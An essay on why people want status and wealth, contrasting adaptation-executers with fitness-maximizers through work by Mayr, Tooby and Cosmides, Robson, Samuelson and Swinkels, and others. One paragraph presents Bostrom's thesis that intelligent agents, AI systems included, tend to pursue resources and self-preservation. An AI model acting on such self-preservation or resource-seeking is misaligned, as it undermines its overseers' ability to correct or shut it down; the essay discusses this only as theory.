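# Adaptation-executers and fitness-maximizers: why people want status and wealth

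## Two ways to explain why people want things

Evolutionary psychologists study the human mind as a product of natural selection, and they try to explain, among other things, why people want status, power and wealth. Any such desire has at least two explanations, which are easy to confuse. Suppose an accountant wants to become head of her department. If a friend asks why, she may mention the salary, or say that she would run the place better than the present head, or that she would like her colleagues to look up to her. She might admit that the thought of a rival getting the post makes her feel slightly sick. These answers describe her present thoughts and feelings, but they don't explain why human beings feel sick when a rival moves up. An evolutionary biologist would say that among the accountant's ancestors, people who cared about their rank left more descendants than people who did not,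 and that she inherited this concern.

The historical answer is plausible, though much of the hard evidence comes from other species. High status most likely helped early humans win mates and compete for resources, according to *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, a study of status-seeking in public argument. *By Reverence, Not Fear* reports that higher-ranking female baboons took in 30% more food than lower-ranking ones, that high-ranking female hyenas have more offspring who survive to maturity, and that rank correlates with fertility in chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets. But baboon rank, unlike an accountant's, rests largely on force, so these findings support the historical answer in her case only by analogy.

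### Proximate and ultimate explanations

The usual names for the two kinds of explanation come from the biologist Ernst Mayr. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August, and gave four causes that he considered equally legitimate. First, warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Second, the bird had inherited genes that make it respond to certain signals from its surroundings, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacks those genes and stays put. Third, the days had become short enough for a warbler to be ready to migrate. Fourth, a mass of cold air came over on the 25th with northerly winds.

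Mayr called the shortening days and the cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes. The ultimate causes were the winter shortage of food and the inherited constitution that thousands of generations of selection had produced. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces a behaviour now, and an ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured that mechanism. Mayr held that a complete account needs both, and that biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing which one they were giving. His example was a dispute over why tadpoles grow legs, in which both sides were right. Earlier writers had explained the legs as an adaptation to life on land, and the physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that a diet of thyroid gland makes legs grow on even the youngest tadpoles, which cannot live on land.

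The accountant's envy and her pleasure in admiration belong to the proximate explanation, and the advantages that rank brought her ancestors belong to the ultimate one. The ultimate explanation does not imply that she secretly wants descendants, and she may have decided years ago to have no children. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, a paper on how biologists talk about purpose, makes the same point about the warbler, whose migration can be explained without attributing to the bird any goal of reproducing.

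Nesse (2018) notes in *Tinbergen's four questions* that Mayr later recommended replacing the word "ultimate" with "evolutionary". Laland and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, would also drop "ultimate causation", though they call the distinctions behind it vital. Nesse describes how, in 1963, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided each kind of explanation in two. Proximate explanation covers a trait's mechanism and its development during the individual's life, while evolutionary explanation covers its ancestry and its survival value. Development matters for status and wealth because an adult's desire for them may owe its present form to selection or to what has happened to her since birth.

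### Adaptation-executers

Fitness is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations. It includes the copies of its genes that relatives pass on because of its help, so biologists often call it "inclusive fitness". An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce.

In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides define an adaptation more strictly, with four conditions. An adaptation is a set of characteristics that develops again in each generation from genes and stable features of the environment. Its genetic basis became established in the species over evolutionary time. This happened because the characteristics interacted with a lasting feature of the ancestral world, called the adaptive problem. The interaction spread the underlying genes better than the rival designs of the time did. None of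 the conditions requires a trait to be useful today, so a trait can meet all four and still harm its owner. Many traits don't meet them, because evolution also leaves by-products of adaptations and the results of chance, and even a desire shared by all humans could be a by-product.

In the same paper, Tooby and Cosmides criticised a view then common among students of human behaviour, that people are "fitness-strivers" who do whatever would raise their fitness in present circumstances. An organism, they wrote, "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Two years later, in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they put the point in the words now usually quoted: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." A fitness-maximizer would choose whatever most raised its fitness in its current situation, while an adaptation-executer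 runs the mechanisms that selection gave it, whether or not they raise its fitness now.

Tooby and Cosmides gave the example of a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who sees her as a fitness-maximizer would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism, if any, produces a liking for salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

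Sugar is a more familiar example. Sweetness is a sign of calories, and sweet things are rarely poisonous. In nature, as *The Human Sweet Tooth* explains, they are mostly honey and fruit. When food was scarce, a strong liking for sweetness led people to eat energy-rich food when they found it. Refined sugar now triggers the same mechanism all day, and *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* lists obesity and diabetes among the results. A fitness-maximizer would have stopped craving sugar by now. Sweetness can also mislead dogs. Antifreeze contains ethylene glycol, which is sweet and poisonous, and it causes a large proportion of their deaths by accidental poisoning.

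Newborns respond to sweet tastes with pleased faces and sucking, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*. Eating sweet things does not seem to strengthen this liking much. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity* describes a review of trials and cohort studies that found no consistent evidence of such an effect in children or adults, though the studies' methods differ enough to leave some doubt.

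The phrase reached a wider audience through a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human rationality, which is available on the site Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky described taste buds as adapted to a world of apples, roast rabbit and near-starvation, but now operating amid cheap chocolate and constant advertising. *Adaptation executors*, an entry on the LessWrong wiki, adds that if taste buds tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

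Not everyone accepts the contrast. Tooby and Cosmides quote the biologist Austin Hughes, who argued in 1987 that any biological explanation of widespread present behaviour must lie in the behaviour's current contribution to inclusive fitness. A milder objection is that maximizing fitness explains why organisms behave as they do, while executing adaptations explains how. This objection has some merit, because where an animal lives much as its ancestors did, both descriptions predict roughly the same behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides themselves accept that talk of maximizing can be a useful aid to thought.

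The two explanations diverge when the environment changes. In Israeli kibbutzim, children from different families who spent their earliest years together in small groups later showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides trace this to a mechanism that dampens attraction between people who were close companions in early childhood. For most of human history such companions were usually kin, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutz it ruled out eligible partners. A researcher who assumes people maximize fitness has to look for a hidden benefit in the avoidance, and with enough ingenuity will always find one, which is a good reason to distrust the method.

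### Wanting as a means and wanting as an end

A drive, such as hunger, is an evolved mechanism that makes some outcome feel rewarding or its absence unpleasant. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that where evolved mechanisms work by seeking goals at all, the goals are immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, and never maximizing fitness.

Philosophers also distinguish terminal desires, for things wanted for their own sake, from instrumental desires, for things wanted because they help to get something else. An instrumental desire can be very different from a drive. Almost everyone in a modern society has reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, because failing to file brings trouble. Yet, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), one would not normally speak of a "drive" to fill in the form.

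The word "useful" causes confusion when it is used for both levels of explanation. A child who licks honey off a spoon wants the sweetness terminally. Selection favoured the liking for sweetness because sweet foods supply calories, but calories are not among the child's reasons. Similarly, a desire for status may exist only because status helped our ancestors reproduce, and still be a terminal desire in the person who has it. People can also want the same thing both terminally and as a means to something else. Bostrom remarks that human beings seem to place some final value on their own survival, and survival is also a means to nearly everything else they might plan to do.

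### Status, dominance, power and wealth

Promotion tends to bring several goods that can also occur separately, and the accountant may want only one of them. Status is respect, admiration and deference that others give freely. Many psychologists call this prestige and use "status" for high rank of any kind. Dominance is rank gained through fear or force. Power is the ability to affect outcomes, including other people's, through control of resources or punishment. Wealth is the stock of resources a person owns.

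| Pair | A case that separates them |
|---|---|
| Status and dominance | A boss whose staff obey out of fear, and whom nobody respects |
| Status and power | A retired surgeon whom younger doctors revere, and who no longer decides anyone's pay, post or treatment |
| Status and wealth | A rich loan shark whom the whole street despises |
| Dominance and power | A mild official who decides which students get grants, and frightens none of them |
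| Dominance and wealth | A penniless prisoner whose fists get him the best bunk |
| Power and wealth | A judge on a modest salary who can send a millionaire to jail |

There is a good deal of research on bosses who rule by fear. *Rebels with a cause?* explains that people usually submit passively to threats and intimidation, but tend to dislike the person responsible and are reluctant to grant that person influence voluntarily. They warm to dominant leaders somewhat in times of economic uncertainty or conflict between groups. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* gives the evolutionary argument for distinguishing dominance from prestige, or freely given deference, made by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White. Dominance is common across social species, but they argued that prestige is unique to humans, who depend heavily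 on learning from one another and defer to skilled people in order to stay near them and learn.

### Three possible answers

The accountant may have reasoned her way to wanting the post. Wealth buys comfort and security, and respect makes other people readier to help, so someone who cared only about her friends and her children's health would still have reason to seek both. Bostrom observes that much of what people accumulate beyond their basic needs serves social purposes, such as status, mates and influence. If such reasoning fully explained the desires for status and wealth, they would be instrumental, and they should fade in anyone who became convinced that having more would bring no further benefit.

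Another possibility is that evolution made people want status for its own sake. Ancestors who had to work out each time that respect would help them would sometimes have got it wrong or not bothered, while those who enjoyed respect could skip the reasoning. This can be called compiling, by analogy with software, because "status helps, so seek it" is reduced to "seek status". Like the taste for sugar, the desire would then be terminal and could persist after it stopped being useful.

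Or she may have acquired the end during her own life. Bostrom gives the example of someone deciding to have a child, who may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake even if they don't much like children now. A man who starts saving for a house and thirty years later cannot bear to spend anything may have gone through a similar change with money. His desire is also terminal, but selection need only have given him the capacity to form such attachments.

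The right explanation may differ between status and wealth, and from person to person. Everyday behavior seldom shows which one is right, because all three accounts predict that people will pursue respect and money as long as these are useful. The informative cases are those where they are no longer useful, such as when someone craves the approval of strangers he will never meet again, or keeps earning money he can never spend.

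Bostrom's paper also sets out the instrumental convergence thesis, which applies to intelligent agents in general, including AI systems. According to the thesis, attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes resources, self-preservation and better technology. If people seek power because they have worked out that it helps with whatever else they want, they are examples of the reasoning that Bostrom expects of intelligent agents with quite different goals. If they seek it because selection or experience gave them a taste for it, their behaviour is weaker evidence about an agent with a different history. An inherited taste would still suggest that power had been useful to many ancestors in many situations.

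## Why selection builds drives instead of a wish for descendants

No known animal wants only descendants and works out everything else from that wish, though this might seem the best design natural selection could produce. Such an animal would eat because food keeps parents alive, and it would care about respect only when respect helped its children. Humans can at least understand the goal, but most of them spend their days on other things. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why people care about food for its own sake rather than only as a means to having descendants. The answer depends on what an animal can find out, and how soon.

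### What a wish for descendants would require

To act on a wish for descendants, an animal would need to know how well it was doing. But it cannot see or feel its fitness, and most of the later generations that determine it are born after the animal dies. An animal can perceive cues that went along with fitness in the past. The anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, gives the example of male attraction. Selection could not have given men a mechanism that detects a woman's age directly, only mechanisms that respond to visible features that went along with age for a long stretch of the past. Women who use contraception now keep for much longer the appearance that once went along with never having borne a child, and men's attraction responds to that appearance.

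An animal might try to learn which foods or friends were good for it by counting its children, but it has too few children for the count to be a reliable guide. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with a creature that reproduces without a mate and has two options. Option A brings one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these odds. The creature does not know which is better, so it tries each once and then sticks with whichever gave more children, tossing a coin if they tied. It sees two children from A and one from B with probability 4/9. The options tie with probability 4/9, and half the ties go to A. So the creature settles on A, the better option, only two times in three.

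A creature born liking A never makes this mistake. It has 5/3 children on average, against 4/3 for one that chooses B. A third of the experimenters end up with B, so they average 14/9 children, or about 1.56 against 1.67. A lineage that grows 7% faster in each generation doubles in size relative to its rival in about ten generations. Ancestors who happened to like A left more children, so the liking spread without anyone having to learn anything.

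Some facts that matter for reproduction are hard or impossible to learn from experience. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, point out that no one can discover by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births in time to use the knowledge. People who have had plenty for generations can't learn from that that famine may still come next year. Samuelson and Swinkels put the chance of a successful birth from a random sexual encounter at about 2%, so even the link between sex and children would be hard to learn this way.

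Even with good feedback, a creature trying to maximize its offspring would still have to calculate how to do it. Symons compares a mind whose only rule is to maximize offspring to a chess program that consists of the single instruction "win". Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, uses the chess computer Deep Blue to show how a workable program differs. Even a powerful machine can look only a few moves ahead, so it scores the pieces and position it would then have, based on how much such things have contributed to winning in many complete games. A liking for being well thought of could work like one of these scores. A hunter who shares meat because he enjoys the approval that day may get help with a sick child three winters later from someone who only heard about the meat, even though he could not have foreseen it.

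Innate knowledge of the chain would also be much harder to evolve than the liking. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that if some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour those whose taste leads to the most children, however complicated the route from carrots to children. A brain born knowing about vitamin A and its effects would require far more lucky mutations. They add that a reasonable description of basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what science knows about nutrition would fill thousands and probably guide eating less well than taste does. Large brains also use a lot of energy, and babies' big heads make childbirth dangerous.

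An animal could inherit a fixed response to every choice and so avoid calculation, but Robson shows that inheriting likings takes fewer instructions. With 100 possible meals, there are 4,950 pairs to choose between. Fixed responses would require 4,950 instructions, while likings require 100 values and a rule to pick the meal with the higher value.

Adaptations can also reflect only the conditions an animal's ancestors met because, as Tooby and Cosmides stress, an animal gets its genes at conception, before it meets the conditions in which it will use them. They compare the last 500 human generations, roughly the time since farming began, with the last 50,000, and give the longer span a hundred times the weight in shaping complex adaptations. They call the relevant past the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", a statistical summary of the ancestral conditions that affected a given adaptation,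 weighted by how common they were and how much they mattered. The eye and the language faculty therefore each have their own, and the term does not refer to the African savanna or any other single place.

Biologists speak of mismatch when present conditions differ from the past conditions that shaped a drive. The usual example is the taste for sugar, but Symons gives a harsher one. The Efe, who hunt and gather in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, took up tobacco and cannabis only recently. Bailey, whose fieldwork Symons cites, reported that about half the men and a third of the women smoked, with devastating effects on their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day to get about twelve hours' supply. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods. Efe men with more goods were more likely to get wives, so smoking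 probably reduced the men's fitness as well as harming their health.

### How much a creature should be left to work out

Some decisions are still better left to the individual creature. Robson and Robalino imagine a forager who must choose which foods to look for and where to look. The benefits of a varied diet hold for thousands of generations, while the best berry patch changes from year to year. So the creature does best if it inherits an appetite for a varied diet but chooses the patch itself. Borrowing a comparison from the economist Ken Binmore, they liken this to a firm's owner who cannot see what the manager sees, and therefore sets the manager's pay and leaves the daily decisions to the manager. But nothing in nature corresponds to the owner, and Tooby and Cosmides warn that talk of evolution's "goal" tempts people to attribute the same goal to the organism.

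Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, formalized this idea. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Robson's agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles with unknown odds, a setup called a two-armed bandit. Each play yields some rate of consumption, which in turn produces children at a certain rate. Robson proved that the agent does as well as possible, whatever the odds, if it values consumption by the children it tends to bring and follows a simple rule of thumb, without needing any beliefs about probabilities. He also proved the converse, that any rule that does as well as possible whatever the odds must lead to the same choices as that utility function.

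The result leaves open why a clever agent should not simply want children and see consumption as the way to get them. Samuelson and Swinkels find that the answer depends on how well the agent understands the world. In their model, an agent gets one chance to accept or reject an option, such as food that a jealous rival is guarding. The agent succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which happens with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It receives rough signals of both probabilities and must turn both into estimates by the same rule, because no brain can carry a separate rule for every situation.

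Let Δ be the true advantage of accepting, *p* − *q*, and let δ be the agent's estimate of it. Success is worth 1 to the agent. Selection can also attach a value *y* to the act of accepting, which amounts to a taste for the food itself. The agent then accepts whenever

*y* + δ > 0.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of *y* is the one for which

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are, on average, equally good. An agent that interprets its signals correctly already meets this condition, so its best *y* is zero and it should want only success. An agent that misreads its signals almost always does better with some direct taste or distaste for the act.

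One of their examples shows roughly how large the effect is. Rejecting always succeeds one time in three, but the agent does not know this, and its signal about rejecting is pure noise, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It perceives *p* exactly, and *p* is also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best direct taste is *y* = 1/3. Working through the probabilities shows that an agent that wants only success succeeds 50% of the time. With the best taste it succeeds about 52.5% of the time, but an agent that knew the odds of rejecting would reach 55.6%, so the taste makes up for only part of the agent's ignorance.

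The strength of a liking therefore need not match the importance of the thing liked. It depends on the mistake the agent would make without the liking, in cases where the agent is close to undecided. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that people need no separate taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. But where a person's own judgement is nearly worthless, the urge should be almost irresistible. For example, people can hold off blinking for only a few seconds.

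This puts a condition on the idea that selection turned the usefulness of status into a direct desire for it. If ancestral humans could see clearly what respect would bring them, a wish for those benefits would have been enough, and there would have been little selection for a desire for respect itself. If they tended to underrate the benefits, because these came late and from unexpected people, a direct desire would have increased their fitness. The second case seems more likely for much of what respect brings, but we can't tell from the model which case is true. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest in passing that people may understand social structure better than they understand the risks of hunting, which counts somewhat against a status drive.

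They also caution against treating every self-defeating craving as a case of mismatch. Cashews are hard to resist in a bowl on the table and easy to leave in the pantry. In their model, this pattern can be useful even in the environment where it evolved, if people judge whether to fetch food more reliably than whether to eat food in front of them. A person who regrets eating the cashews may therefore still have the appetites that best served her ancestors.

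People can still want children in all of these models. Rayo and Robson use a utility function that adds a term for the action itself to the agent's actual fitness. Such an agent cares about both children and food, and will give up some expected children for more food. Rayo and Robson list prestige, along with food, sex and a nice view, among the things people want as ends in themselves.

### Learners that do better with the wrong reward

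The economists give their agents either beliefs or a learning rule chosen to suit the problem. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) instead simulated creatures that had to learn for themselves. The creatures used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more of a number called reward. They learned only from reward, while the experimenters measured their fitness separately. The experimenters tried 3,240 ways of assigning reward to find the one whose learners ended their lives with the most fitness. This search stands in for natural selection, and it has a parallel in AI training.

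In one simulated world, food lay in one corner of a small grid and water in another. Every meal added a point of fitness and water added nothing, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The learners that ended up fittest were penalized for being thirsty, even though thirst did not directly reduce fitness. The penalty had to be about the right size, because when not being thirsty was too rewarding, the creatures spent more time with their thirst quenched and ended with less fitness. Water here is like respect or money for people. It does not help reproduction by itself, but it is necessary for things that do.

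A second experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, produced a more dramatic result. The creature lived on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the creature could see it only when standing on it. When the creature ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The creature built a model of its world as it went along and used it to plan, but it wrongly assumed that it could see the whole state of the world at each moment.

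| What the creature found rewarding | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only (reward equals fitness) | 1.09 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus doing what it had not done recently | 408.7 |

The creature with the "correct" reward did far worse than chance. After finding food in one place, it expected food there again, and in most runs it got stuck. The best reward weighted eating at about 0.15 and novelty at about 0.99. Seeking novelty kept the creature moving round the corridors, although its beliefs about where food would appear were as wrong as before.

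The learner had an unusual handicap, and Singh and colleagues had included novelty among the possible rewards because they expected it to help. The huge margin is therefore little evidence of how much a drive would have helped a real animal. The experiment does show that a creature can have more offspring by wanting something other than offspring, and the reason is the same as in Samuelson and Swinkels. Singh and colleagues note that a reward equal to fitness would lead to the best behaviour given a long enough life, a stable world and a learning method sure to find that behaviour in the end, but real animals die before then.

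### Drive against calculation: an illustration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeking rank raises an individual's fitness by 1 unit in 80% of situations and lowers it by 1 unit in the other 20%, while holding back leaves it unchanged. An agent with a drive to seek rank always does so, and averages 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. An agent without the drive judges each situation and seeks rank only when it expects to benefit. If it judges correctly 70% of the time, it gains 0.56 from the good situations (70% of 0.80) and loses 0.06 in the bad ones (30% of 0.20), for an average of 0.50.

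The thinking agent loses because its caution is usually a mistake. The probability that it wrongly judges that rank won't increase its descendants is 0.24, while the probability that it correctly judges this is 0.14, so the odds still favour seeking rank. Its judgment contains some information, but too little to outweigh the ancestral experience built into the other agent.

Now let the world change so that rank pays in only 30% of situations.

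| | Rank pays in 80% of situations | Rank pays in 30% of situations |
|---|---|---|
| Always seeks rank | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Follows its own judgement | 0.50 | 0 |

The driven agent keeps seeking rank and averages −0.40. The other agent averages 0 because its gains and its losses from mistakes are now both 0.21. Selection would begin to weaken the drive in the new world, but this would take generations, and individuals born in the meantime would still have the old drive.

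In general, if seeking rank is beneficial in a share *s* of situations and the thinking agent is right in a share *r* of all situations, the driven agent averages 2*s* − 1 and the thinking agent averages *r* + *s* − 1. The drive is better exactly when *s* is greater than *r*, meaning that the strategy is more dependable than the agent's judgement. A drive is therefore less useful to a species with better judgement. In the original world, an agent that was right 90% of the time would average 0.70 and beat the drive.

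Human judgement may well be that good about some kinds of rank. But our ancestors had motives before they had much intelligence. Robson notes that the brain's reward centres are in evolutionarily ancient structures, while the frontal lobes, which support deliberate decisions, expanded much later. An actual drive also need not be as inflexible as the one in the illustration. It can be a weight added to the person's own estimate, like the *y* of Samuelson and Swinkels, so someone who loves rank will still decline a contest he is sure to lose.

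### The case for flexible fitness-maximizers

Human behavioural ecologists study how people's behaviour varies with their circumstances, and whether the variation serves reproduction. Many of them think that explaining behaviour by inherited drives makes people seem too rigid. In a 1988 commentary quoted by Symons and by Tooby and Cosmides, Robin Dunbar traced the variety of social systems within a species to a single rule, and suggested "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". The same rule would then produce different behaviour in different surroundings. Dunbar doubted that humans had more than a handful of universal traits.

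Field studies lend this some support. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than other men of their age. Crook and Crook concluded in the same year that Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman has several husbands, promoted fitness under certain conditions of farming, landholding and taxation. The anthropologist Paul Turke suggested that people could cope with conditions like these, which their distant ancestors never met, through conscious thought, because it lets them imagine how a social situation will play out. On this view, the accountant who wants to run her department needs no special drive for rank, because she can see what brings advantage where she lives, as a Yanomamö man can.

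Tooby and Cosmides reply that we should expect inherited mechanisms to produce flexible behaviour, because the mechanisms can be conditional. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiata* usually starts life as a female and becomes male when it is the largest fish in its group. Each fish adjusts to its circumstances by following the same inherited rule. People could likewise share a rule such as "seek whatever earns respect here" and behave very differently in an office and in a forest village.

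Symons makes a different objection, that counting children reveals little about minds. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks surely have more children than people who don't, but no one would study eyesight or reflexes by comparing their families, or conclude that selection had produced a truck detector. Chagnon's correlation likewise fits a taste for violence, a taste for respect, a habit of copying successful men, or a good deal of cool calculation, and Chagnon did not claim otherwise. This is a fair criticism of the method, but the same data don't rule out Turke's suggestion either.

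A last argument for the behavioural ecologists is that the human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, which seems unlikely for a species with outdated instincts. Tooby and Cosmides attribute most or all of this growth to better food production and public health, successes so large that they would hide the failure of almost every other evolved mechanism. They add that competition for rank cannot explain the growth, because one person's gain in rank is another's loss.

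### One process at two levels

The milder objection is that maximizing explains why animals behave as they do and executing explains how, which is compatible with all these facts. Robson's converse result strengthens this objection. If any rule that always succeeds leads to the same choices as a utility function based on expected children, an observer who saw only the choices could accurately say that the creature acts as if it were maximizing its number of children, even if it had never thought about children.

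Robson's agent maximizes a function of consumption, so it behaves as if it were maximizing fitness only while consumption leads to children in the way it used to. If the agent gets reliable contraception, it will keep choosing the gamble with the richer food and have no children. The two-level description explains well how drives arose, but people who claim that humans maximize fitness today are mistakenly using it to predict behavior in a new environment.

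In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects to Robson on different grounds. Vromen argues that Robson's scenarios leave out ideas from other evolutionary work, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. If the mind consists of specialized mechanisms and quick rules of thumb, it may have no single scale for valuing food, sex and respect. The case for drives would still hold, because people could seek respect by following a rule of thumb, without a utility function that gives it a value.

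### Evidence that separates the views

As with the kibbutz, the useful evidence comes from new environments where an old cue no longer predicts fitness. A fitness-maximizer should change its behaviour there as soon as it has the information it needs, while an adaptation-executer should keep following the cue.

Family size is the clearest case. Symons points out that most people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could. They must know that larger families are possible, because everyone knows of couples with ordinary means and very large families. Tooby and Cosmides mention the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families average more than ten children, yet few outsiders have shown any interest in following their example. People have also used great ingenuity to develop contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. They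 are certainly using the kind of foresight Turke describes, but for goals other than having more descendants.

A defender of maximizing could answer that parents choose to have fewer children to raise them better, and so end up with more grandchildren. This claim can be tested, but it would also have to hold for childless couples, who can gain only through relatives. Turke himself, with Patricia Draper, proposed an explanation closer to the adaptation-executer view. Prosperous women who live far from their relatives may feel poor, because for most of human history a woman's resources depended largely on the kin around her. They would then adjust to the old cue of having few kin nearby by limiting their families, as if times were hard.

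A fitness-maximizer should have adapted to money more easily than to any other new resource, since money can pay for the food, housing and care of more children. Yet Tooby and Cosmides report that prosperous people in modern industrial nations have fewer children than many poorer families in the same societies. So prosperous people do not want money mainly to have more descendants. We cannot tell from birth rates whether they want the money itself, the rank that comes with it, or only the comfort and safety it buys.

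## What the status drive is aimed at

"Seek status" is too vague to be an inherited instruction. Newborns don't know what job titles are, and what earns respect in a monastery would earn little on a trading floor. If selection gave people a desire for status, it must have tied the desire to something a brain can recognize, either at birth or after some learning. The four main proposals about what this was disagree about when people will keep wanting status after it stops being useful.

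### Four possible targets

The simplest proposal is that the status drive is aimed at a few fixed cues. People would be born able to recognise certain sights and sounds, such as an admiring gaze, a lowered head or a warm tone of voice, and would find them rewarding. A child would learn which actions bring these cues, but the cues themselves would never change. Male attraction seems to work partly like this, and such a status drive should misfire just as easily. Someone with this drive would enjoy a paid actor's bows but feel nothing on reading a letter that announced a great honour.

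Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, also starts from inborn reactions but combines them with a powerful learning system. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain in two. One part, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that the genes specify and determines what counts as a reward.

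The theory has to explain how the inborn part of the brain connects to the cortex. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague whose work he admires, even though his brainstem could not contain the idea of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that small circuits learn to predict, from activity in the cortex, what the inborn part is about to do. Once trained, such a circuit can set off the reaction itself. For example, a child first jumps at a skittering spider, and later feels uneasy at the word "spider" or in the corner of the basement where one appeared.

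Byrnes thinks a similar process makes people care what others feel. Inborn detectors for faces and voices trigger a signal when another person is present, and with learning, thinking of someone triggers it too. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws attention away from your own bodily feelings, so your brain treats any feeling it represents at that moment as the other person's. If that person is a friend and the feeling is pleasant, your brain produces a reward. The friend is often looking at you at such moments, so you are rewarded when your friend is pleased with you.

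*Social drives 2* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, calls this "approval reward". People feel pleasure when friends and people they admire feel good about them or their actions, and displeasure when those people feel bad about them. Imagining these reactions produces a weaker version of the same feelings, and Byrnes guesses that some people seek approval reward 10,000 times a day. Byrnes also suggests that a separate drive to feel feared leads people to pursue dominance. *Social status part 2/2* explains leadership by these feelings rather than by an inborn drive to lead, because people who enjoy being admired or feared tend to end up leading.

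Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the predicting circuits, but calls the specific account of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". No one has yet identified the groups of neurons it requires.

Eli Tyre, who also writes about AI safety, thinks the status drive is aimed at the abstract idea of status. In Tyre's view, people learn what high standing means in their own society, and their motives and plans then attach to that idea. Tyre argues that one could list the physical features that heterosexual men tend to find attractive, but no one could write such a list for status, which may depend on money, technical skill, scientific citations or victory in war. People also spend decades on careers that would have meant nothing to their distant ancestors. Tyre thinks selection somehow made people want status even though it is abstract, as fitness is.

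A serious objection, which Tyre also raises, is that we may be defining status as whatever kind of esteem people turn out to pursue, in which case they will always seem to aim at it well. Biologists can define fitness without asking what people want, so they can show that people fail to maximize it, but no one has defined status that independently.

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that people learn to seek status, knowledge and wealth from a general drive for control over the future, called empowerment, rather than having a special drive for status. The main exceptions to this general drive are sexual attraction and the feelings, such as love and empathy, that bind people to family and allies.

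Klyubin and colleagues, whom Cannell quotes, gave empowerment a mathematical definition in 2005. In a version that later researchers often use, it is

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*).

Here *A* is a sequence of actions the agent could take, *S* is the state of the world at some later time, and *I* is the mutual information between them, meaning how much one learns about *S* from knowing *A*. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A clerk who could bring about four outcomes in her office would have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and a promotion that raised the number to 32 would give her 5 bits.

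Cannell argues that infants first learn to control their limbs, and then discover that what happens to them depends heavily on what their parents believe and want. They try to influence those beliefs and desires too, and status-seeking grows out of this. Adults don't have to work this out each time, because the learned value of status becomes a habit of judgement. So Cannell thinks we inherit a desire for something close to power, while Byrnes thinks we inherit a desire for certain feelings, and Tyre thinks we inherit a desire for status itself.

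### Four test cases

These accounts agree about an ordinary promotion, which brings smiles, approval, standing and control together. They disagree more in unusual cases.

| Case | Fixed cues | Byrnes: approval and learning | Tyre: the idea of status | Cannell: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige on a forum where no one sees a face | No appeal | Appealing, because text resembles approval in person | Appealing, because the forum has a ranking | Appealing if members can influence one another |
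| Levelling up a video game character alone | No appeal | Appealing if the player imagines an audience | No appeal unless it gives rank among players | Very appealing |
| Wanting both the popular lunch table and a film career | Explains the table better than the career | Two desires with a common source | One idea behind both | Two routes to influence |
| Flattery from a chatbot known to flatter everyone | No appeal in plain text | Can be pleasant | No appeal | No appeal unless it brings some control |

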